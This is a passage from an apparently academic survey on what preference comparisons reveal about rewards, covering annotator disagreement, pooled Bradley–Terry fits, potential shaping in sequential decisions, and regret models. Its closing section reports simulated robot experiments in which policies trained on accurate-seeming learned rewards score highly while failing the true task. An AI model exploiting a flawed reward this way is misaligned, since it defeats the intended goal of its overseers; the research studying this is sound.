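The more strongly people disagree, the fewer of them choose the medium response. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, under which one choice per person from three responses identifies the whole distribution of weights, provided that the number of people is unlimited and the features vary enough between the sets of responses. The theorem also assumes a mixed logit, in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and each person's errors follow the logit formula. Without the weighted sum, choices among one set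 of responses would have no connection to choices among another, and Fishburn's problem would return with four or more responses.

### Average reward and anonymous pairs

A developer who trains one chatbot for everyone may not need the full distribution, since a common goal is to maximise the average of people's rewards. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prefer averages to some alternatives because shifting one person's arbitrary zero point cannot change the order of the averages. Such a shift can change which response has the highest minimum reward, as with several reward models. They prove that, under weak conditions, only averages and other weighted sums always keep the same order after these shifts.

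Anonymous comparisons do not generally reveal the average reward, however. Suppose 60% of annotators favour response A by 3 and 40% favour response B by 8, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The first group picks A 95.3% of the time and the second group 0.03% of the time, so A wins 57.2% of all comparisons. Yet the average reward is higher for B, by 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4. If everyone instead favoured A by 0.29, A would also win 57.2% of the time, but A would have the higher average reward.

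A limit on the size of each annotator's reward difference narrows the range of possible averages, but the average may still favour either option. If no one's reward difference exceeds 8, a win rate of 57.2% for A is compatible with any average from about 1.5 in favour of B to about 3.1 in favour of A. A higher limit widens this range.

Three papers prove general versions of this result:

- Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, consider people who never err but differ in what they want. For any method of learning from anonymous comparisons, there is a population for which it gets the order of the average rewards wrong.
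- Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that under the Bradley–Terry model the error in the average rewards can be arbitrarily large, even with only two kinds of people and two responses.
- Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility of learning the order to any continuous link function.

The proof by Procaccia and colleagues compares two populations in which response b wins two thirds of the time. In the first, everyone's reward for b is 0.69 higher than for the alternative. In the second, half the people almost always choose b and the other half choose it about a third of the time. If the half that almost always chooses b preferred it even more strongly, their choices would barely change, but the population's average reward difference could grow without limit. An algorithm receives the same win rate from both populations, so it must return the same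 answer for both.

An average of 1.4 in favour of B also requires a unit of reward to mean the same for everyone. As with the experts and crowd workers, the people who favour B by 8 may care more than the others or just choose more consistently. Shirali and colleagues add that how to combine people's rewards is a social question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

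### What a pooled Bradley–Terry fit estimates

Developers usually fit a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices, even when annotators differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it.

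The best-fitting rewards make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate. Shirali and colleagues show that the reward implicit in DPO's policy ranks responses in the same way.

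Average win rates and rewards give the same order when there is a single judge, but the orders can differ when there are different judges. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else. The fitted reward therefore favours leaving the information out, although including it would only slightly bother most users and would greatly help the rest.

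The win-rate ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer happens to sample. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses:

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Annotators choose the second response over the first 50.2% of the time. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the second. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two are equally common, the second response ranks highest. If the third makes up 4%, the first ranks highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data of the same kind would not resolve the discrepancy.

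Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer option appeared as an alternative could change the win-rate ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Procaccia and colleagues construct a population in which a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Response a has the highest average win rate. Adding an exact copy of c gives b the highest average instead, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it. Language models often write several similar answers to a prompt, so Procaccia and colleagues propose giving responses that resemble many others less weight in the fit. This protects the ranking against duplicates but does not recover the average reward.

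*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if rewards are weighted sums of features and feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit's weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights. Each person counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices. For a single pair, this variance is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent, 0.045 if their reward difference is 3, and 0.0003 if it is 8. People with strong preferences therefore have the least influence relative to the size of those preferences.

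Aouad and colleagues consider this undesirable, and in the Pell Grant example it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious, because a chatbot that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. They add that the Borda count has another drawback, because annotators can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit ranks responses by average reward when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one, with some probability of small differences between them. Differences in taste then act like ordinary noise. The condition fails when people who like one long answer tend to like other long answers, or when some responses are more controversial than others.

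*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility under the policy the method learns.

### Recovering the average from anonymous pairs

The impossibility theorems put no restrictions on people's rewards for each response. If rewards are instead weighted sums of known features, comparisons of very similar responses can reveal the average weights. The logistic curve is almost a straight line near zero, so a small reward difference t gives a choice probability of about 0.5 + t/4. When everyone's reward difference is small, the average choice probability therefore depends almost entirely on the average reward difference.

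Suppose 60% of people value an extra thousand words at 3 and 40% at −8, so the average weight is −1.4. The longer of two responses then wins as follows:

| Extra length | Longer response wins | Average weight implied by the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 57.2% | 0.29 |
| 100 words | 46.9% | −1.25 |
| 10 words | 49.65% | −1.40 |

The majority favours the longer response when the difference is large, because each person's choice is then nearly certain and the larger camp wins. It favours the shorter one when the difference is small, because people who feel strongly then lean further from 50% and so have more influence. The general condition, which Aouad and colleagues take from Fox and colleagues (2012), is that the feature differences must vary continuously and cover every direction around zero.

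This takes a lot of data. A share of 46.9% is two standard errors below 50% after about 1,000 comparisons, but a share of 49.65% needs about 82,000. It also requires that someone who dislikes a thousand extra words dislikes ten extra words exactly a hundredth as much, and that such a small difference still affects their choices. Comparisons of pairs cannot reveal how widely people's weights are spread in this way, because equal numbers of people with opposite weights always split evenly between the two options.

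Aouad and colleagues assume instead that, for each pair of responses, people's reward differences are spread symmetrically around the average difference. If the average is zero, people who lean toward A are balanced by people who lean equally far toward B, so the vote splits evenly. Shifting everyone toward A makes the average favor A and raises A's share above 50%. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher average reward. The normal distributions that economists usually assume in a mixed logit satisfy this condition.

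Like Manski's maximum score, the sign estimator matches as many of the observed choices as possible, but it does so to handle differences between people rather than an unknown noise distribution. It recovers the order of the average rewards. If rewards are weighted sums of features that vary as described above, it also recovers the ratios of the average weights. Its error shrinks at the same slow rate as maximum score's. Simulations have tested it on asymmetric populations.

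Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled Bradley–Terry fit can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward in every pair, the condition under which the sign estimator succeeds.

Symmetry is least plausible where the average matters most. In the 57.2% example, 60% of people lie 4.4 above the average difference and 40% lie 6.6 below it, so the sign estimator would pick A although the average favours B. The estimator would also leave out the Pell Grant information if most users slightly preferred something else. Comparisons can sometimes show that symmetry is false. Under symmetry, majority choices follow the order of average rewards and cannot form a cycle, so the cycle in the example from Procaccia and colleagues rules symmetry out. But the absence of a cycle does not confirm symmetry, because a single win rate of 57.2% fits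 both a symmetric population and an asymmetric one.

### Labels linked to people

Asking the same person twice gives information that anonymous labels lack. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two different annotators disagree about a pair with how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. The difference between these rates measures lasting disagreement between people. It separates the two populations that both choose A 57.2% of the time:

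| Population | Two different people disagree | The same person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours A by 0.29 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 60% favour A by 3, 40% favour B by 8 | 49.0% | 5.4% |

This assumes that a person's tastes stay the same between the two answers and that the errors are independent. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Whether annotators hold stable preferences at all is an empirical question.

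Repeated choices do not show whether people had a preference. Saravanan and colleagues note that forced choices hide ties, refusals and judgements that two answers cannot be compared. If people with no preference pick at random, a win rate of 57.2% could come from 14% who prefer A and 86% who have no preference. Letting annotators abstain directly reveals the share with no preference.

Knowing how much people disagree is still not enough to calculate the average reward. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate the variance of people's reward differences, then add a correction for it to DPO. The correction approximates the average choice probability with the first terms of a series, which works if people differ only moderately. In the 57.2% example, the differences are so large that the formula gives a choice probability of 1.59, which is impossible.

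An exact method requires a label from every type of user on every pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that, given these labels, the pairs on which all types agree are enough to recover the average reward difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one person chooses A over B are the exponential of that person's reward difference. Multiplying these odds across people gives the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B, which equal the exponential of the summed reward differences. The logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of people, is the average reward difference.

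For a panel of three people who favour A by 3 and two who favour B by 8, the sum is 9 − 16 = −7, which gives the correct average of −1.4. But such a panel would be unanimous only about once in 9,400 votes, and unanimous for A only about once in ten million. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss function that trains a policy directly from such votes must ignore every vote that is not unanimous if it is to find the best policy.

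Developers can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each type of user and averaging the results. If the types weren't recorded, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues is designed to infer them from several labels per annotator. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and retraining one policy per type, with each annotator's labels weighted by those probabilities. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that there are a limited number of types and that the prompts people see are unrelated to their type. Shirali and colleagues object that algorithms of this kind are not guaranteed to find the right types.

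Even when the types are known, the average can depend on differences that are very hard to measure. In the 57.2% example, B has the higher average only if its supporters favour it by more than 4.5, which means choosing it more than 98.9% of the time. If they favoured it by 4, they would choose it 98.2% of the time instead of 99.97%, and the average would favour A by 0.2. A few mistaken choices by B's supporters could therefore reverse the result.

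## What is proved for sequences of decisions

The results so far apply to isolated choices, but many choices affect what comes later. Replacing an engine today lowers the engine's mileage tomorrow, and a chatbot's opening sentence limits what it can sensibly write next. People who plan ahead weigh an option's immediate reward together with what follows from it. We can infer from their choices how these combined values compare, but not how much of each value comes from the immediate reward.

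### Present and future rewards

Economists and computer scientists describe such problems in the same way. At each step, a person is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's rewards relative to this period's. The total value of action a in state s is then:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′)

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the total value of the best action there. If chance affects the next state, the formula uses the average of V over the possible next states.

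Suppose an engine operator has a discount factor of 0.5. Running a low-mileage engine earns 5 and leaves it with high mileage. Running a high-mileage engine earns 0, and its mileage stays high. Replacing an engine costs 1 and provides a low-mileage engine for the next period.

| Mileage | Decision | Immediate reward | Discounted future value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 5 | 1 | 6 |
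| Low | Replace | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| High | Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High | Replace | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The best plan is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one. An operator whose errors follow the logistic curve keeps a low-mileage engine 98.2% of the time and replaces a high-mileage one 73.1% of the time.

From these frequencies, an analyst can recover the gaps between the total values, which are 4 at low mileage and 1 at high mileage. In a static problem, those gaps would be differences in reward. Here, replacing a high-mileage engine has the higher total value but the lower immediate reward. To find the immediate rewards, the analyst would have to subtract the future values, which the choices do not reveal.

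This operator plans as if later choices will be free of errors, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Economists usually include later noise in the total values. Skalse and colleagues prove that both kinds of behaviour leave the same ambiguity in the reward.

John Rust stated in 1994 that dynamic models of this kind are generally not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what is missing. They consider people who know the probabilities of moving between states and whose choices contain noise that is independent from one period to the next. The data show what these people choose in each state over two periods. Proposition 2 of the paper states that the data determine the utility of every option except one, the reference option, once the analyst fixes four things:

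- the discount factor
- the distribution of the noise
- the reference option's utility in the current period, in every state
- the total value of choosing the reference option in the next period, in every state.

If the analyst fixes any of these differently, other utilities will fit the same data equally well.

The proof starts from the choice probabilities, which give the gap between each option's total value and that of the reference option. Next period's choice probabilities show how much better the best option will be, on average, than the reference option. The analyst must add the reference option's own future value to this difference to get the value of the future as a whole, and can then subtract that from the total values.

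### Potential shaping

Computer scientists know the same ambiguity as potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. A potential Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the engine example, we can give low mileage a potential of 4 and high mileage a potential of 0:

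| Mileage | Decision | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Original total value | Shaped total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 5 | −4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Low | Replace | −1 | −2 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| High | Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High | Replace | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The gaps between the total values are still 4 and 1, so the operator behaves as before. An operator who replaces a high-mileage engine gains 2 from shaping now but loses 4 in the next period, a loss worth 2 today. The gains and losses cancel in the same way at every later step. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it lowers the total values of both options equally.

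In the original column, however, the immediate reward for replacing a high-mileage engine is 1 lower than for keeping it, while in the shaped column it is 1 higher. The operator's choices therefore do not reveal even the sign of the difference in immediate rewards.

The shaped rewards also show why choices cannot identify the discount factor. Both states have a value of 2 under these rewards, so the future is equally good whatever the operator does. An operator with the same rewards who ignored the future would therefore make the same choices. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the result that every dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one.

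*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents the two fields' results side by side. For a given discount factor and transition probabilities, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a shaping term averaged over the possible next states. The potential Φ has one free value for each state, just as Magnac and Thesmar's reference option has one unknown utility for each state. If the discount factor is zero, the shaping term is −Φ(s), which cancels like the prompt constant in the static case. If the discount factor is positive, the term does not cancel in the differences in immediate reward, because different actions lead to different states.

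Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of the reference option. Suppose an analyst knows that replacing an engine costs 1 at either mileage. At low mileage, the total value of keeping the engine is 4 higher than that of replacing it, so V(low) = −1 + 0.5 · V(low) + 4, and V(low) = 6. At high mileage, replacing is better, so V(high) = −1 + 0.5 · 6 = 2. Subtracting the discounted future value from the total value of keeping gives immediate rewards of 5 at low mileage and 0 at high mileage, as in the original column.

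Kang calls this assumption a normalization because it doesn't restrict which choices the model can represent. Unlike in the static case, though, such a convention can change the differences between options. Setting the reward for replacement to zero at both mileages would be harmless, because every reward would rise by 1. But if the analyst wrongly believed that replacing a high-mileage engine costs 3, keeping it would seem better than replacing it by 2 in immediate reward instead of 1. The assumption is then an empirical claim about how the cost of replacement varies with mileage.

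Choices still identify comparisons between complete plans. Suppose one plan is to choose some option now and the reference option next period, and another is to choose the reference option in both periods, with the best choices afterwards in each case. Magnac and Thesmar prove that, given the discount factor and the noise distribution, the data determine the difference in value between these plans. At high mileage, keeping the engine now and replacing it next period is worth 1, while replacing it in both periods is worth 0, under both the original and shaped rewards.

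### Several environments or discount factors

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing two people can resolve the ambiguity if they have the same reward function but different discount factors or environments. Each person's choices alone leave one free value per state. Requiring one reward function to explain both sets of choices gives linear equations in these values. If the two decision problems differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a single constant added to every reward.

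Suppose a second engine operator has the same rewards but is about to retire and ignores the future. This operator keeps a high-mileage engine 73.1% of the time, so the immediate reward for keeping it must be 1 higher than for replacing it. For the first operator, the total value of keeping it is 1 lower than that of replacing it. The difference of 2 must come from future value, so with a discount factor of 0.5, a low-mileage engine must be worth 4 more than a high-mileage one in the next period. This rules out the shaped rewards, under which the two engines are worth the same.

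We can also use the data to check the assumption that the operators share a reward function. At low mileage, the retiring operator's gap is 6 and the first operator's is 4, so the difference is again 2. If the two differences did not match, no shared reward function could explain both operators' choices.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this approach cannot identify the reward if shaping the true reward in one environment can give the same new reward function as shaping it in the other. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the requirement for identification into a rank condition that an analyst can check from the discount factors and transition probabilities. In a simulated grid of 100 squares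 where moves sometimes failed at random, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two discount factors, and also from two failure rates.

They also prove that no number of people is enough if part of the state changes independently of everyone's actions and of the rest of the state, as the weather or the price of fuel might. Adding a bonus to every action on days when fuel is expensive would not change anyone's choices, because those choices do not affect the price. For the same reason, the prompt constant in RLHF remains unidentified when the chatbot's responses do not affect which prompts arrive.

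Restricting the form of the reward can help in such cases. Rolland and colleagues study a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes on its own. Observing two such firms does not identify an unrestricted reward function, but it does determine the reward exactly if the analyst knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment.

### Comparing trajectories

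So far, the data have been people's own decisions. In RLHF, judges instead compare trajectories that an AI system produced, and developers can control where they start and stop. Skalse and colleagues assume that judges compare trajectories by return, the discounted sum of a trajectory's rewards. Their theorems cover whole trajectories, which begin in one of the environment's starting states and continue indefinitely, and fragments, which can start in any state and stop after any number of steps.

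| Unlimited data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (theorem 3.8) | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories (3.9) | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments (3.10) | At least the unit, and in some environments much more |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories (3.11) | At least the unit and the same kind of shaping |
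| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories (3.12) | The unit and the same kind of shaping |

In every row, the rewards for steps that cannot occur also remain unknown. With whole trajectories, this includes steps that cannot be reached from any starting state.

**Noisy fragments.** Theorem 3.8 seems to contradict the static result that comparisons never reveal the zero point or the unit. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which shows a state but no action and has a return of zero by definition. If judges prefer keeping a low-mileage engine to the empty fragment 99.3% of the time, the log-odds are 5, so the reward for that step is 5.

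The empty fragment therefore provides the zero point, much as an outside option does. The unit comes from a separate assumption that the analyst knows how noisy the judges are.

Developers could avoid showing an empty fragment by comparing one step with the same step followed by another. The difference in returns is the discounted reward of the second step. But judges must still assign zero reward to anything a fragment does not show. If they imagine what would happen next, the comparison no longer measures the reward of the second step.

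Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every whole trajectory by the potential of its starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, this shift cancels in every noisy comparison between whole trajectories.

In the engine example, suppose every trajectory starts at low mileage. The best plan has a return of 6, and replacing the engine every period has a return of −2. The shaped rewards lower both returns by 4, so the difference is still 8. If some trajectories also start at high mileage, comparisons between the two starting states distinguish the reward functions. The best plan's return is 4 higher from low mileage than from high mileage under the original rewards, but the same from both under the shaped rewards.

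Comparisons of whole trajectories can therefore reveal more than people's own decisions, which never compare one starting state with another.

**Noiseless comparisons.** When judges never err, how much their comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with a single state and two actions. With a discount factor of 0.5, the actions' rewards would be 1 and 1.5. Taking the better action once is then worth as much as taking the worse one twice, since 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5. This tie fixes the ratio of the rewards, leaving only their unit unknown. In another of their environments, a first step has a positive reward and all later steps have a reward of zero. Any positive value would put the trajectories in the same order, so the comparisons reveal almost nothing about its size.

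For whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove only that the data leave at least the reward function's unit and shaping undetermined. In some environments, the data leave more undetermined.

**Lotteries.** Knowing the order of outcomes may not be enough to choose well when actions have uncertain results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Judges who never err rank the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is the right choice only if the prize is worth more than 10.

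Asking judges to choose between lotteries, which specify a probability for each trajectory, reveals the relative sizes of returns without relying on the judges' errors. If they are indifferent between the safe outcome and a gamble with a 47.6% chance of the prize, the prize must be worth 11. Theorem 3.12 applies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that such choices determine utilities up to location and scale. Here the utilities are returns, and because their location is unknown, the choices cannot rule out shaping with equal potentials in all starting states.

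### When judges compare regret

All these theorems assume that judges add up the rewards in what they see. Knox and colleagues argue that people may instead judge how good the decisions were, and give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but has not yet hit anything. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but people would probably prefer the second.

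Their alternative uses regret, which measures how much value a segment of behaviour loses compared with the best possible decisions. Without randomness, regret is the value of the first state minus the sum of the segment's return and the discounted value of its last state. In the engine example, keeping a high-mileage engine for one step has a regret of 2 − (0 + 0.5 · 2) = 1, while replacing it has a regret of 2 − (−1 + 0.5 · 6) = 0. Under the same reward function, a judge with logistic errors therefore prefers replacement 73.1% of the time when comparing regret, but only 26.9% of the time when comparing immediate rewards.

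Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the set of optimal policies. The link can have any shape, including one where judges never err, as long as judges prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time and choose evenly when the regrets are equal. The proof relies on regret never being negative and being zero only when every action in a segment is optimal. The segments that judges rank highest therefore show which actions are optimal in each state.

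The theorem does not identify the reward function itself. Shaping changes a segment's return and the values of its first and last states by amounts that cancel, so regret stays the same. Comparisons based on regret therefore cannot distinguish the original engine rewards from the shaped ones.

Knox and colleagues also give three cases in which comparisons of summed rewards fail to identify even the optimal policies. The first is noiseless judgement, as in the example with the prize. The second arises when tasks can end at different times but judges see only segments of equal length. For example, if an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward leaves all comparisons of equal-length segments unchanged, but the agent now gains 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. The third is single-step segments with an unknown discount factor, because a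 single step gives no information about how much future rewards count.

These results are consistent with those of Skalse and colleagues, who assume a known discount factor and allow fragments of different lengths. Adding a constant to every reward changes the return of a long fragment more than that of a short one, so comparisons between them would reveal the constant.

A developer who assumes judges compare summed rewards when they compare regret will learn negative regret as the reward. In the engine example, the learned rewards are 0 for keeping and −4 for replacing at low mileage, and −1 for keeping and 0 for replacing at high mileage. Each is 1 lower than the corresponding shaped reward from earlier. Training on them in the same environment with the same discount factor would still produce the best plan. But a developer who read them as immediate rewards would conclude that replacing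 a high-mileage engine costs less than keeping it.

The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that judges can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues found that the model predicted people's preferences in a simulated delivery task better than summed reward did.

### Dividing a response's reward among its tokens

When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. Under the logistic link, comparisons of complete responses identify each response's total reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, but not how much each token contributes.

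Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and judges compare "It is 56" with "It is 54". Here are two ways to divide the same total rewards, treating each word or number as one token:

| Token | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 1 |
| is | 0 | 2 |
| 56 | 2 | −1 |
| 54 | 0 | −3 |
| Total for "It is 56" | 2 | 2 |
| Total for "It is 54" | 0 | 0 |

Both divisions predict that judges prefer the correct answer 88.1% of the time. They differ by potential shaping without discounting, with potentials of 1 after "It", 3 after "It is" and 0 at the end of the response. Skalse and colleagues note that when each action determines the next state, a reward that depends only on the state and action can include shaping by any potential. This applies here because the current text and the added token determine the next text. Every division of the totals corresponds to some choice of potentials.

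As with the engine, even the difference in reward between two actions in the same state can be ambiguous. The rewards of two possible first tokens can differ by any amount if the rewards of later tokens offset the difference.

DPO implicitly picks one way to divide a response's reward among its tokens. The log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so multiplying each token's log-ratio by the penalty weight gives that token a score. But comparisons of whole responses do not show that the judges liked a token with a high score.

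The division does not affect which policy is best when training rewards only complete responses, because such training uses only the totals. It does matter if a developer uses the scores to stop a bad response early or to highlight the sentence that judges disliked. For example, the running total after "It is" is 0 under the first division and 3 under the second, although the text is the same and could lead to either answer.

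Judges could compare unfinished responses, but developers would then need to know whether the judges were rating only the visible text, as the summed-reward model assumes, or also guessing how it would continue, as the regret model assumes. The two models agree for complete responses to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues point out that the models agree when both segments start in the same state and end in final states, and each action's effect on the state is not random.

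The same problem arises in conversations with several turns. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models treat each comparison as a single step. Suppose a chatbot can either guess what a user wants or ask a clarifying question. A judge who rates only the immediate usefulness of the reply may prefer the guess, while one who considers the rest of the conversation may prefer the question. The first judge's labels do not show how much weight training should give to later turns. The second judge's labels already take those turns into account, so adding future rewards during training would count them twice.

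### New environments and counterfactual predictions

Developers often learn a reward function in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another, such as a real road. Economists do something similar in what they call a counterfactual, a prediction of how people would respond to a new policy. Two reward functions that fit the original data equally well may lead to different predictions in the new environment or under the new policy.

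Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows how large the difference can be when the reward depends on the next state. Suppose a replacement engine is sound 90% of the time and worn 10%, and replacement has an average reward of −1. The operator's choices depend only on this average. A reward of −26.25 for a sound engine and 226.25 for a worn one has the same average, so it explains the choices equally well. If a new supplier's engines were sound only half the time, the average under this reward would be 100.

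The theorem applies to every action whose transition probabilities change. For any target number, some reward function fits the original choices and makes that number the action's average reward in the new environment. The proof uses two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new, which always have a solution because the old and new probabilities differ.

The theorem does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because the rewards for a sound engine and a worn one cannot then be adjusted separately. Comparing trajectories also avoids the problem, since judges see which engine arrived. The remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment. This holds only if the shaping term depends on the state that actually occurs and the discount factor stays the same. Rewards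 learned by comparing whole trajectories can therefore be used to choose a policy in a new environment, as long as every transition in the new environment was also in the old one.

The guarantee fails if the reward function depends only on states and actions, because the shaping term is then calculated from the old transitions. If suppliers could now provide only high-mileage engines, replacing one high-mileage engine with another would cost the operator 1 and bring no benefit under the original rewards, but the operator would gain 1 from it under the shaped rewards.

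Aguirregabiria (2010) and Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) examined which counterfactual predictions survive when the reward is not identified. The engine example can illustrate the distinction, using the operator's logistic errors to predict how often the operator would replace a high-mileage engine:

| Change | Prediction from the original rewards | Prediction from the shaped rewards |
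|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| A subsidy of 1 for every replacement | 84% | 84% |
| The reward for replacement doubles | 58% | 84% |
| The operator stops caring about the future | 27% | 73% |
| Replacements have high mileage | 27% | 73% |

Both reward functions give the same prediction for the subsidy because it adds the same known amount to each, so they still differ only by shaping. Doubling the reward for replacement also doubles the shaping term in it. This discourages replacement under the original reward, which is −1, but encourages it under the shaped reward, which is +1 at high mileage. The last two changes alter the discount factor or the transitions, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

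*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that choices also identify the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. This holds because shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. Choices also identify how people would behave if some of their options were removed, and how much value they would lose. An analyst could therefore predict the effect of removing one of a doctor's treatment options without knowing the doctor's reward function. According to the paper, comparisons under new transitions or a new discount factor generally need further assumptions.

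Rolland and colleagues show that behaviour in a new environment is still predictable exactly when observing another agent there would not narrow down the reward function any further. They tested this in a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent. The wind changed independently of the agent's actions, so no number of observed agents could identify the reward. But observing four agents, each facing a different distribution of wind directions, was enough to predict the best policy under any other distribution. In the investment model, observing firms under two levels of uncertainty about productivity was enough to predict behaviour under a third level at least 15 times as high, even without restricting the form of the reward.

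## Experiments in which the true reward is known

To measure how well a method recovers a reward function, researchers need to know the true one. They can't directly observe what a real annotator values, so some experiments fix the reward in advance. In most of them, a computer program makes the comparisons and bases its choices on a reward that is hidden from the learning algorithm. In others, researchers teach people a reward, such as the points in a game, and ask them to compare examples of play. Experiments on language models often use an existing reward model as the true reward, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

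These experiments can show whether a method recovers the reward and how much its errors reduce the true reward obtained, but not whether real annotators behave as assumed. A simulated judge makes only the errors its programmer chose. People who have just learned the point values in a game may not judge like people who rate chatbot answers by their own standards.

Knowing the truth also helps researchers to work out why a method failed. Three causes call for different remedies, and more than one can be present at once:

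| Cause | Sign of it in an experiment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-identification | A wrong reward fits the data about as well as the true one, and more data of the same kind do not help | Different comparisons, or a further assumption about the reward |
| Wrong choice model | With the same reward and the same pairs, results improve when the learner's model matches the judges | A different model, or judges who follow the assumed one |
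| Too little data | Errors shrink as more comparisons of the same kind come in | More comparisons, or more informative ones |

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They produced trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert policy, and labelled pairs of trajectories using the true reward. They then fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained a new policy on the network's scores.

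| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The bad policies earned high scores under the learned reward, so policy training was not at fault. In the reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one, while the true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6.

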